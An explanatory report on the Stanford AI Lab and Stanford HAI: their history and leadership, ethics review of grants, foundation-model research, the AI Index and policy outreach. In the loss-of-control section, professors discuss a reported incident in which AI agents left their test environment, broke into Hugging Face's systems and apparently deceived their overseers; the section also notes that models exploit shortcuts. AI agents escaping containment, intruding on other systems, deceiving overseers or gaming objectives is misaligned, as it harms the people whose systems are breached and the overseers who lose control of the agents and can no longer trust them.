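# The Stanford AI Lab and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI

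## How did the Stanford AI Lab give rise to HAI, and how are the two connected now?

The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) is a technical lab where professors and doctoral students work on machine learning, robotics, computer vision and language. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is a university-wide institute that opened in 2019. It funds research in all seven of Stanford's schools, runs courses for executives and congressional staff, works on policy, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report of data on the field. By "human-centered" HAI means AI that is guided by its effects on people, augments them instead of replacing them, and is inspired by human intelligence. People from SAIL did much of the work of starting HAI. Since February 2025 the lab has formally been part of the institute, though it still belongs to Stanford's Computer Science Department.

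John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded SAIL in 1963, more than half a century before HAI began. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), the lab's researchers did pioneering work on expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, and later built the first driverless car to complete the 130-mile DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. By 2018, more than 100 doctoral students were doing research there. The lab is on the second floor of the computer science department's building, and according to Stanford AI Lab's *About Us*, doctoral applicants apply through the department.

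### From a driveway to an institute

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who directed SAIL until 2018, first raised the idea behind HAI in her driveway in the summer of 2016. She was talking to John Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician who was then Stanford's provost (its chief academic officer) and was buying the house behind hers. As they recalled in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li told him that as provost he had helped humanists take up new technical methods, and that Stanford now needed "another arrow coming back the other direction", from the humanities and social thought into technology. She objected that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering, that very few were women or came from underrepresented groups, and that hardly any philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists had a say. Her criticism applied to labs like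 SAIL as much as to companies.

The idea took almost three years to become an institute. Li spent a sabbatical at Google as chief scientist of AI in its cloud business, saw how much money the industry was investing in AI, and became more committed to the plan. In 2017 she began discussing it with Marc Tessier-Lavigne, Stanford's new president, and brought in two fellow computer science professors to work it out in detail: James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, and Christopher Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics. Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, and Li asked him to run the project with her. They then recruited a bioengineer, an economist, an applied physicist and a political philosopher. Several deans encouraged them, including Jonathan Levin of the business school, who is now Stanford's president.

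In the university's more official account, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Adams writes that HAI was the first initiative to come out of a long-range planning process that Stanford began in 2017 by inviting faculty, students and staff to submit ideas. Both accounts can be true. The talk in the driveway came a year before the planning process, so the idea can hardly have come from that process. Li and Etchemendy more likely used it to get the university's formal backing for something they were already designing.

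They announced the initiative on October 18, 2018, and began their case for placing it at Stanford with SAIL, citing McCarthy, the driverless car and the lab's long record in computer vision. They then argued that the lab's kind of expertise was not enough and that the law school, the medical school and the humanities departments had to be involved. Synced's *Fei-Fei Li Named Co-Director of Stanford’s New Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) still described Li as the lab's director that week. Manning took over the lab the same year.

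HAI formally opened on March 18, 2019, with a symposium at which Bill Gates and the governor of California spoke. By Adams's count, it had 200 participating faculty from all seven schools and had already supported roughly 55 research teams. It planned to hire at least 20 faculty and to share a future 200,000-square-foot building with a new data science institute.

Stanford HAI (2024) names Li, Etchemendy, Manning and Landay as HAI's founders. Only Li and Etchemendy were co-directors at the launch, while Manning and Landay were two of the six associate directors. Landay later became a co-director. SAIL's faculty page lists Li and Manning as core members and Landay as an affiliate, but it does not list Etchemendy, so it would be incomplete to say only that HAI grew out of SAIL. Etchemendy brought philosophy and a former provost's knowledge of how the university works, neither of which Li could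 have found in the lab.

### The people in both

The lab and the institute had no formal tie for HAI's first six years, but Manning held posts at both. He directed SAIL from 2018 to 2025 (Stanford AI Lab, 2025) and was an associate director of HAI from its opening. His successor at SAIL, Carlos Guestrin, who once led Apple's machine learning team, is a senior fellow at HAI. Counting Li, three SAIL directors in a row have held positions at HAI.

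The overlap extends below the directors. In August 2026, the Stanford AI Lab faculty page listed 32 core and 26 affiliated members, not counting five former or emeritus professors. As of November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* lists 27 people as director, founding director, associate directors or senior fellows. Ten people are on both lists. Percy Liang, who leads HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is on the lab's list but not HAI's, although Stanford Computer Science's *Artificial Intelligence* calls him an HAI senior fellow.

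| Person | At SAIL | At HAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Core faculty, director until 2018 | Co-founder, founding director |
| Christopher Manning | Core faculty, director 2018–2025 | Co-founder, senior fellow, associate director from 2019 |
| Carlos Guestrin | Core faculty, director since 2025 | Senior fellow |
| Emma Brunskill | Core faculty | Associate director |
| Yejin Choi | Core faculty | Senior fellow |
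| Dorsa Sadigh | Core faculty | Senior fellow |
| Percy Liang | Core faculty | Head of CRFM, senior fellow according to his department |
| James Landay | Affiliated faculty | Co-founder, director |
| Surya Ganguli | Affiliated faculty | Senior fellow, associate director from 2019 |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Affiliated faculty | Associate director |
| Rob Reich | Affiliated faculty | Senior fellow, associate director from 2019 |

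The overlap is greatest at the top of HAI. Among the 12 professors whom HAI currently groups as associate directors, only Brunskill is core SAIL faculty, and Kochenderfer and Reich are affiliates. The other nine include a law professor, a physicist, a scholar of international security and Ge Wang of the music department. Only six of SAIL's 32 core members, or seven counting Liang, have a listed role in running HAI or are among its senior fellows.

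Guestrin has given a much larger figure. In Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), he told an interviewer that "a large fraction of the core SAIL faculty, some 40-plus members," were involved in HAI. This could mean that more than 40 SAIL professors were involved, or that the core faculty numbered more than 40 and a large but unstated share of them were. Neither reading fits the lab's own page very well, since it lists only 32 core members, and Guestrin was probably counting some affiliates too. A bigger problem is that he counted anyone whose research HAI had funded as involved, and HAI has funded more than 415 professors across the university, according to Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs*. A past grant is a real but loose connection, and it doesn't give the recipient any part in running the institute.

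### The 2025 integration

Until 2025 SAIL was formally separate from HAI. In July 2024 Stanford HAI's *Research Centers & Partners* still listed the lab alongside groups such as a law and governance lab and a project on open virtual assistants. The two were already cooperating, however. In 2022, for instance, HAI was offering its corporate members a special membership in SAIL's own affiliate program (Stanford HAI, 2022).

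On February 17, 2025, HAI and the Computer Science Department jointly announced Guestrin's appointment and a new status for the lab. Their announcement, *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab* (Stanford HAI, 2025), described SAIL as "a joint laboratory between the Computer Science Department and HAI". In the interview HAI published three days later, Guestrin instead said SAIL would become "a center within HAI", like CRFM or the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but would still set its own research and education goals.

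These arrangements differ, at least in principle. A joint laboratory belongs to two organizations, and neither can decide its future alone, while a center within an institute ordinarily answers to that institute. Guestrin seems to have recognized the ambiguity, since he went on to call SAIL "HAI's arm or partner" in technical work, and an arm would have much less freedom than a partner. HAI's later descriptions tend to present SAIL as belonging to HAI. Its 2025 annual report refers to "integrating" SAIL into HAI, and the lab now comes first in HAI's *Centers & Labs* list. HAI describes the units on that list as part of the institute and lists outside partners on a separate page.

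Guestrin also said that the integration was in a sense "not a big change", and that it recognized a collaboration already under way. What is known of the lab since then supports this fairly well, though he had an obvious reason to reassure his colleagues.

SAIL stood to gain mostly support. Guestrin mentioned HAI's communications, events and "development", the university word for fundraising, which a computer science lab with a small administrative staff does not do on HAI's scale. HAI gained a formal claim to the university's main center for technical AI research, where previously it had the cooperation of individual professors. Landay, then a co-director, gave the more principled reason that "AI and human-centered AI should not be separate fields". The chair of Computer Science, Mehran Sahami, spoke of deepening the lab's collaborations across his department, HAI and the rest of the university.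 In its annual report, HAI claimed "new pathways for collaboration in research and education" but gave no examples.

In their announcement, HAI and the department gave no budget for the lab and did not explain which of them pays for its staff. They also did not explain whether HAI has any say when the department hires an AI professor, whom SAIL's director reports to, or what happens if the department and the institute want different things from the lab. The joint announcement of Guestrin's appointment suggests that both may have had some part in choosing him.

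SAIL's own website mostly leaves out HAI. The lab's notice of Guestrin's appointment thanked Manning and welcomed the new director but did not mention the integration. In June 2026, 16 months after the change, the *About Us* page did not mention HAI either, and it directed press inquiries to the School of Engineering. However, the page still named Manning as director, so it was evidently out of date and cannot show that the lab is keeping its distance from HAI.

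Two other pages are better evidence. Stanford AI Lab's *SAIL Postdoctoral Fellows* invited applications by December 2025 for two-year positions starting in autumn 2026, so it dates from well after the integration. Applicants apply to SAIL and name at least two SAIL professors they would like to work with, and the call does not mention HAI. Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* describes a program for corporate members that the lab still runs itself. SAIL therefore kept control of at least some of its recruitment and income. That fits Guestrin's promise of independence, and it fits the phrase "joint laboratory" better than "center within HAI", but it does not show who would prevail in a dispute.

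### The 2026 merger

On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that had supported data-heavy research across the university since 2018. The combined organization kept the HAI name. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, its industry program and a record of $60 million in research grants. Stanford Data Science brought fellowships for young researchers and Marlowe, a computing cluster built around the graphics chips that AI work requires. Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* puts Marlowe's cost at $30 million.

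Landay now runs the institute as its only director. Li gave up day-to-day leadership but kept the title of founding director. She co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, and, in a separate appointment, advises President Levin on AI across the university. Etchemendy stays on as a senior fellow and adviser. Emmanuel Candès, the statistician who started Stanford Data Science, became an associate director responsible for computing resources. Li had set up the institute to be led by a philosopher and a computer scientist together. Without a philosopher at its head, the institute now has to get its breadth from the associate directors.

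In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era*, Landay gave scale and speed as the reasons for the merger. Research on health care, the cosmos or education needs large and often sensitive datasets and the means to apply AI to them, and Stanford had put these in separate organizations. He wants "team science at scale", with groups of 20 to 30 people in which professors and students work with professional engineers, data scientists, designers and managers. He estimates that a traditional university lab has about five people.

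Stanford has announced no changes to SAIL as a result of the merger. The university's announcement does not mention the lab, even where it lists HAI's research centers, and Landay, Li and Hennessy did not mention it in the interview. SAIL still appears to be a joint laboratory. It is listed first among HAI's 11 centers and labs, a longer and more varied list than the one it joined. Seven of the 11 came from Stanford Data Science and cover subjects such as causal inference, sustainability and neural data.

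The Marlowe computing cluster is the part of the merger most likely to matter to the lab, because the lab's researchers need expensive computing power to train and test models. But Stanford Data Science built Marlowe in 2024 for data science and AI research generally, and Stanford announced no special access for SAIL when it moved the cluster under HAI.

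## What does "human-centered" mean at HAI, and does it change technical research?

HAI's three-part definition of "human-centered" has barely changed since the institute opened. Stanford HAI now lists the three principles as human impact, augmentation and intelligence, an order that spells out the institute's initials. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), Etchemendy named the same three at the launch but put human intelligence first, as a bet that it would inspire future AI.

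A project to build AI tutors shows what the principles would require of a researcher. Six Stanford professors from computer science, education and psychology asked HAI for a large grant to develop the tutors and test them online and in schools. Their proposal went to the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel that examines projects before HAI funds them (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

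On augmentation, the team had written that its tools would "force-multiply teachers". The panel asked what in the design would make a tutor more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them, and the team promised to design every system assuming a teacher is in the room. On human impact, the panel saw a problem in the plan to optimize for long-term engagement. A system rewarded for keeping students can score well by focusing on those who are easiest to keep and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. The team agreed to test the tutors on diverse groups and to work with experts in educational equity.

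To follow the intelligence principle, the team would look to research on how people learn. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley researcher who studies children's thinking, said at HAI's launch that children generalize well from small amounts of data and AI does not. But this principle is a guess about what will produce better AI, and following it doesn't protect anyone. The panel didn't ask the team about it.

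Landay has taken the idea of augmentation further. In his field, human-computer interaction, designers traditionally start from the needs of the person using a system. He argues that AI designers must also consider the communities a system affects and, once it is widely used, society as a whole. In the tutoring project, the user is a student, the community includes teachers and parents, and a question for society is whether schools would hire fewer teachers. In 2025 he said that AI and human-centered AI should not be separate fields, which fits this view. When engineers make the technical choice of what to reward a tutor for, they also decide which students get help.

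These principles may be too broad to rule anything out. HAI's call for small research proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, gives preference to work that fits them, but its examples include supervised learning, robotics, law, the history of AI and gender studies. Almost any AI researcher at Stanford could fit into one of these areas. Applicants are also asked "in what ways, if any" their project relates to HAI's framework for human-centered research, so they can apparently answer that it does not.

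The ESR's organizers partly concede the point. In advice to the National Science Foundation published by Stanford HAI (2024), they imagine a team building a tool to help doctors make decisions. The team promises that the tool will augment doctors, not replace them, so that doctors will not rely on it too much. The organizers write that panelists might find this principle insufficient on its own and ask how the tool's design puts it into practice. The slogan therefore has little effect unless someone with influence over the project asks that question.

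### The Ethics and Society Review

At HAI's launch, Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, complained that AI had no review process like the one in social science. HAI started its own, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), about a year later. The idea began when Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, sent an email about a rejected grant proposal, observing that university ethics boards consider risks to human subjects but not to society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had worked on the proposal, recalls turning her comment into the ESR in a *Q&A* published by Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences.

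Under federal rules, institutional review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many AI projects do not study people directly, so they often get no ethics review. But researchers nearly always need funding, and HAI agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the new review process.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to its vulnerable groups and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which design decisions put the principles into practice. Bernstein and his colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

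HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments for the applicants and privately score their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying cases and decides which teams can go ahead and which must respond. The teams that must respond revise their plans with the panel's chairs, usually by email. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this takes one to two weeks. The panel then makes a recommendation, but HAI keeps the right to decide. The panelists have included philosophers, anthropologists and medical ethicists, as well as Emma Brunskill and Dorsa Sadigh of SAIL.

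In the pilot year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, or 39% in all. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the seed projects and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research, but the sample was so small that the published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of the researchers whose proposals had passed without revision would do so only if they had to.

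The interviews are more informative about what changed. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of those had changed the project's main research question. Another six had barely started but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect, and the remaining one had already collected the data that worried the panel.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few participants had chosen to apply to HAI because of the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than their colleagues. The survey also left out the six large projects, even though the panel had sent back every one of them. The review probably changed some research, since several people described how, but nobody knows how many of them would have made similar changes anyway.

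Some of the changes were technical. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was designing buildings that use sensors and machine learning to respond to their occupants' well-being. Panelists feared that employers would use the data to monitor staff. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), her team started considering new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data, and expanded its research into how people want their information used.

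In another case, the panel settled for much less. A team developing workplace stress sensors recognized that oppressive employers and governments might misuse them. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what they would do about the risks once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper.

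Ethics requirements elsewhere in AI have often produced little. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), researchers often skip the statements that are supposed to accompany their papers, or write very little and treat them as a formality. The ESR has the advantage of reaching researchers before they do the work, while they are waiting for funding. Strong evidence on how much ethics review changes research is scarce, though. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including those of ethics review at major AI conferences, did not consider whether such review shapes research.

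The ESR is still running. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers. HAI required a one-page ESR statement with seed grant applications due August 18, 2026, and uses the panel's recommendations as one of its selection criteria. It is less clear whether large projects still go through the review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* call, which offers up to $500,000 in the first year, does not mention the review, though HAI lists the requirements for full proposals separately.

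The ESR's biggest limit is that it covers only grant programs that choose to take part. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can get funding elsewhere. For the same reason, a SAIL professor with a company-funded project may never encounter the panel.

### Foundation models and openness

At the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), HAI's aims are part of the technical work. HAI launched the center in 2021 under Liang, along with a report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The report, which had more than 100 authors, introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. It covered both how these models work and how they affect society.

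Critics immediately objected to the name "foundation models." In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said these systems already had a name, large language models. She argued that people who searched for the new term would not find the earlier criticism, or learn that Google had fired its AI ethics co-leader, Timnit Gebru, after a dispute over a paper on such models. Other critics thought the word "foundation" gave the technology too much credit.

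Liang replied that a foundation is not a whole house, and that these models still need adapting before use. He had also chosen the word because so much would rest on them, and he called them "shaky foundations". The report had also warned that badly built foundations are "a recipe for disaster". Its category included models that combine images and text, not just language models. These points reasonably answer the charge of flattery, but they don't address Whittaker's point about what people would find when they searched.

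Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised a more basic objection when she asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to develop and use the models. Liang's defense of the name does not address this, and a center devoted to foundation models would find it hard to conclude that nobody should build them.

CRFM has done more to change how researchers measure these models. Developers used to report mainly how accurate their models were, often on tests they chose themselves. In 2022 the center released the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which runs models from many developers on the same tests and publishes the results. HELM scores them on accuracy and on qualities such as fairness, bias and toxic language, so a user can see whether a more accurate model is worse in other ways. It puts the human impact principle in a form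 engineers can use, and unlike the ESR it applies to models built outside Stanford. The center later began grading companies on openness in its Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Liang and his collaborators also build their own language models openly, through a project called Marin. Marin's researchers publish their code, data and experiments as they go, including the experiments that fail, so outsiders can check how a model was built and learn from the mistakes. Many companies that call their models open release only the finished model.

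HAI promises this kind of openness across its work, including free access to research, software, models and teaching materials. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the institute's four founders argued that modern AI grew out of openly shared data and code, and that companies were now sharing less. Google DeepMind, for instance, had introduced six-month embargoes on papers. The founders wrote that universities can keep publishing because they do not answer to shareholders.

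The founders did not discuss the risk that other people will misuse what universities release, but their institute's reviewers take it seriously. The ESR's organizers found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects, and warned that misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the lab. One team realized that its algorithm for predicting the toxicity of new chemicals could help someone develop poisons. It consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help. A team in that position cannot tell from HAI's three principles whether it should publish its model.

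### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

The ESR's organizers found bias in 80% of HAI projects, a risk of worsening inequality in 60% and threats to privacy in 45%. Their list of common risks does not include loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. This is partly because HAI gives small grants for projects such as medical or teaching tools, which are unlikely to produce dangerous autonomous systems.

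HAI scholars do discuss the danger. HAI and the Hoover Institution, a policy center at Stanford, organized a conference on AI regulation whose first day dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, published on September 22, 2026, three professors considered a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said researchers already knew that individual models exploit shortcuts to meet their objectives, but she was struck that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, argued that groups of models can develop properties that single models lack, and that the science of such groups has barely begun. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, was more worried by what looked like deliberate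 deception than by the coordination, and saw "genuine cause for concern".

Their proposals included independent testing, transparency, public oversight, designing systems for safety from the start, and spending far more on studying how AI behaves. Some of this overlaps with AI alignment research, which is mostly technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and detecting when they don't. The HAI discussion gave more attention to who should test the systems and who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under HAI's principles, a catastrophe is one of many ways AI could affect society, alongside bias and lost jobs. Many alignment researchers would put it first, because people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

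## What do the AI Index and HAI's policy work do?

HAI can attach conditions to its own grants but has no authority over companies or governments, so it tries to inform them through the AI Index, courses for officials, policy papers and direct advice to governments. HAI publishes many totals for this work, but it is much harder to tell whether the work has changed anyone's decisions.

### How the AI Index is made

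The AI Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts every few years to report on how AI is affecting people's lives. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) names Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, as the Index's founding director. The first Index report came out in 2017, two years before HAI opened. By 2021 the Index was based at HAI, which still calls it "an independent initiative" at the institute.

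A small team at Stanford, led by Sha Sajadieh, produced the ninth edition of the AI Index, released on April 13, 2026. The team mostly compiles data that other organizations have collected. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the editors thank Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, along with GitHub, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, and the data firms Lightcast, Quid and Zeki.

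An 18-member steering committee oversees the work. Its chairs are Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. Seven members are at Stanford, including Landay, and five hold posts at companies: Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase, Juan Carlos Niebles of Salesforce and Shoham of AI21 Labs. All 18 co-authored the report. The editors list Manyika as a contributor to the chapters on the economy and science, but they do not list Clark as a contributor to any chapter.

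AI companies also help pay for the Index. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), an outside summary, lists the sponsors as Google, OpenAI, the IT company Infosys, Quid, the National Science Foundation and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, the institute's page for the 2024 edition, lists all of these except Infosys. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a $78,000 grant in September 2021, under the funder's program on risks from advanced AI.

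Google and OpenAI are therefore sponsoring a report that measures their own products. Even so, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about some of their largest systems, such as the size of the training data. The Index's dependence on company data is probably a bigger weakness than its sponsorship. The editors acknowledge that much of the field's data comes from organizations with a stake in AI's success, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

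### What the 2026 edition found, and how it has aged

The editors' main conclusion was that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage it. Several of their findings bear on this:

- Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%, although private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.
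- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best performance rose in one year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline.
- Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model at reading analog clocks got them right only 50.1% of the time.
- Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.
- Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing.

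The editors warned against taking the investment gap at face value, because the Chinese government also finances AI through state funds. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) estimates that those funds deployed $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. That figure can't simply be added to the private total, because only some of the money went to AI and the estimate covers more than two decades.

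Some of these findings became dated within months. The gold medal already looks modest, since systems from two Chinese companies achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, AFP reported that July in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The 2.7% lead was between models available in March, and Anthropic alone released new flagship models in June and November. But journalists continued to use the Index, and the Associated Press cited it in September on China's rise.

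According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI had said in February, before the Index came out, that the SWE-bench benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The Index's editors warned that AI measurements were becoming harder to rely on, but they still put the near-100% SWE-bench figure in the first of their 15 main takeaways.

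The finding about young workers has held up better, though the evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. All three researchers contributed to the Index's economy chapter, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics.

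### A dispute over counting models

South Korea's government challenged one of the Index's best-known statistics, the number of "notable" AI models each country produces. The April edition credited South Korea with five models for 2025, third behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Ten days later, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the report had omitted some models and that, after the ministry asked for further checks, HAI would raise the count to eight. DigitalToday (2026) lists all eight.

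The ministry had an interest in the result, since five of the eight models came from a program the government was promoting, and it presented the correction as global recognition of Korean AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026), the Index had listed no Korean models in its 2024 edition and only one in 2025. HAI deserves credit for correcting an error, but a country whose officials watch the rankings is more likely to get a correction than one without such officials.

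The other counts have also changed. By the end of April, Business Data Solutions was listing 59 models for the United States and 35 for China. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including older ones, so the total for any year can rise after the Index has reported it.

This makes it risky to compare one edition with the next. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The next edition's first counts for 2025 were higher for both countries, which suggests growth, yet its editors reported that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI had added many 2024 models between the two editions.

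HAI publishes a list of revisions to the report and makes the underlying data public so others can check it. Smaller errors still occur. The report puts generative AI use in the United Arab Emirates at 64% of people, while HAI's own summary, by Lynch, puts it at 54%.

### Ranking countries with the Global AI Vibrancy Tool

HAI also turns Index data into a ranking of countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a website that compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, such as journal publications, private investment and AI laws passed. HAI groups the indicators into eight "pillars". According to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), the pillars cover research, infrastructure, the economy, education, government policy, public attitudes, diversity and the responsible use of AI.

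Combining counts of papers and laws with dollar amounts requires a common scale. Each indicator then has a weight within its pillar, and each pillar has a weight in the country's total. The default weights, chosen by a panel of experts, reflect the Index team's view of what matters most, but users can change them.

An invented example with two pillars shows how much this choice matters. Country A is strong in research and weak in policy, and Country B is the reverse.

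| | Research | Policy | Score if research counts for 70% | Score if research counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| Country B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 62 |

Country A ranks first if research counts for more than about 57% of the total, and Country B ranks first if it counts for less, even though nothing about either country changes. The right weighting depends on what someone means by a country being good at AI, so it can't be determined from the data.

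The top of the real ranking is fairly secure. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the 2025 scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. Only extreme weights would put China ahead. But the other 33 countries must all score between zero and India's score, so neighbors are less than a point apart on average. A slight change in the weights or the data could move one of these countries several places.

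The United Kingdom ranked third in the 2024 release, according to TechRepublic's *Stanford Report*. India then took its place, but not necessarily because of the weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new release also added a year of data and used a streamlined set of indicators. These differences are a good reason not to read the change in rank as a sudden Indian advance or British decline.

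HAI addresses the problem of weights by letting users choose their own. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), Vanessa Parli, then the institute's director of research, said that people define a country's standing in AI differently and that her team built the tool to allow for this. This is a fair answer for people who use the website, but most people will only see a headline based on the default weights, and HAI itself publicizes that ranking. Adjusting the weights also can't fix a doubtful indicator. For instance, counting AI laws rewards a country for passing many of them, whether or not they are good.

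### Training officials and giving advice

HAI's best-known course for policymakers is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, a three-day program that brings senior staff from both parties to Stanford every August. They visit university labs and hear from professors, technology executives and civil society groups about subjects such as health care and international security. According to HAI's 2024–25 annual report, 25 congressional staffers attended the fifth boot camp, and 43 faculty and scholars took part. A one-day version for California drew 44 staffers from the state's executive and legislative branches.

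The online courses reach far more people. HAI and the General Services Administration, which provides services to other federal agencies, run a series on how AI works, how governments can use it and how to limit the risks. More than 10,000 people registered for it over three years, according to Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025). HAI also reports that 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries took a free course it offers with Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants.

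These numbers are evidence of demand, but they don't show what officials learned or whether they later wrote better rules. Many people who register for an online course may never finish it. The boot camp is much smaller but may well matter more, since a few congressional aides who draft legislation and know whom to call at Stanford could have more effect than thousands of people watching lectures.

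In 2024–25, HAI's scholars also published nine policy briefs, two longer issue briefs and two white papers, and responded to four federal requests for comment. More than 70 Stanford faculty members and scholars worked on these publications. In October 2026, 16 of them answered a request from the Food and Drug Administration about regulating medical devices that use generative AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy* page. Agencies may receive a great many comments, so a response is weak evidence of influence unless the agency adopts something from it.

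HAI also advises policymakers directly. Li briefed the United Nations Security Council in December 2024, and Yejin Choi, an HAI senior fellow, briefed it in September 2025. HAI researchers also contributed to California's 2025 report on frontier AI. The institute pays for graduate students to spend a summer in Washington, where one drafted bills for Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican.

HAI often says such work "informed" a policy, a vague claim. For example, it says its policy team helped inform the European Union's AI Act, but it does not name a provision that the team affected. San Francisco is a more convincing, though small-scale, example of a government putting HAI scholars' research to a specific use. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and HAI senior fellow, worked with the city to start using an AI system that searches its laws. His lab had developed the system to help remove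 needless requirements.

The AI Index has a much larger audience. The 2025 edition had 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September 2025, and more than 440 news stories covered it in its first week. South Korea's complaint is better evidence of the report's importance than these figures, because a ministry would be unlikely to bother correcting a report it expected people to ignore. But the complaint only suggests that the ministry cared about the ranking, not that it changed any policy as a result.

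### The National AI Research Resource

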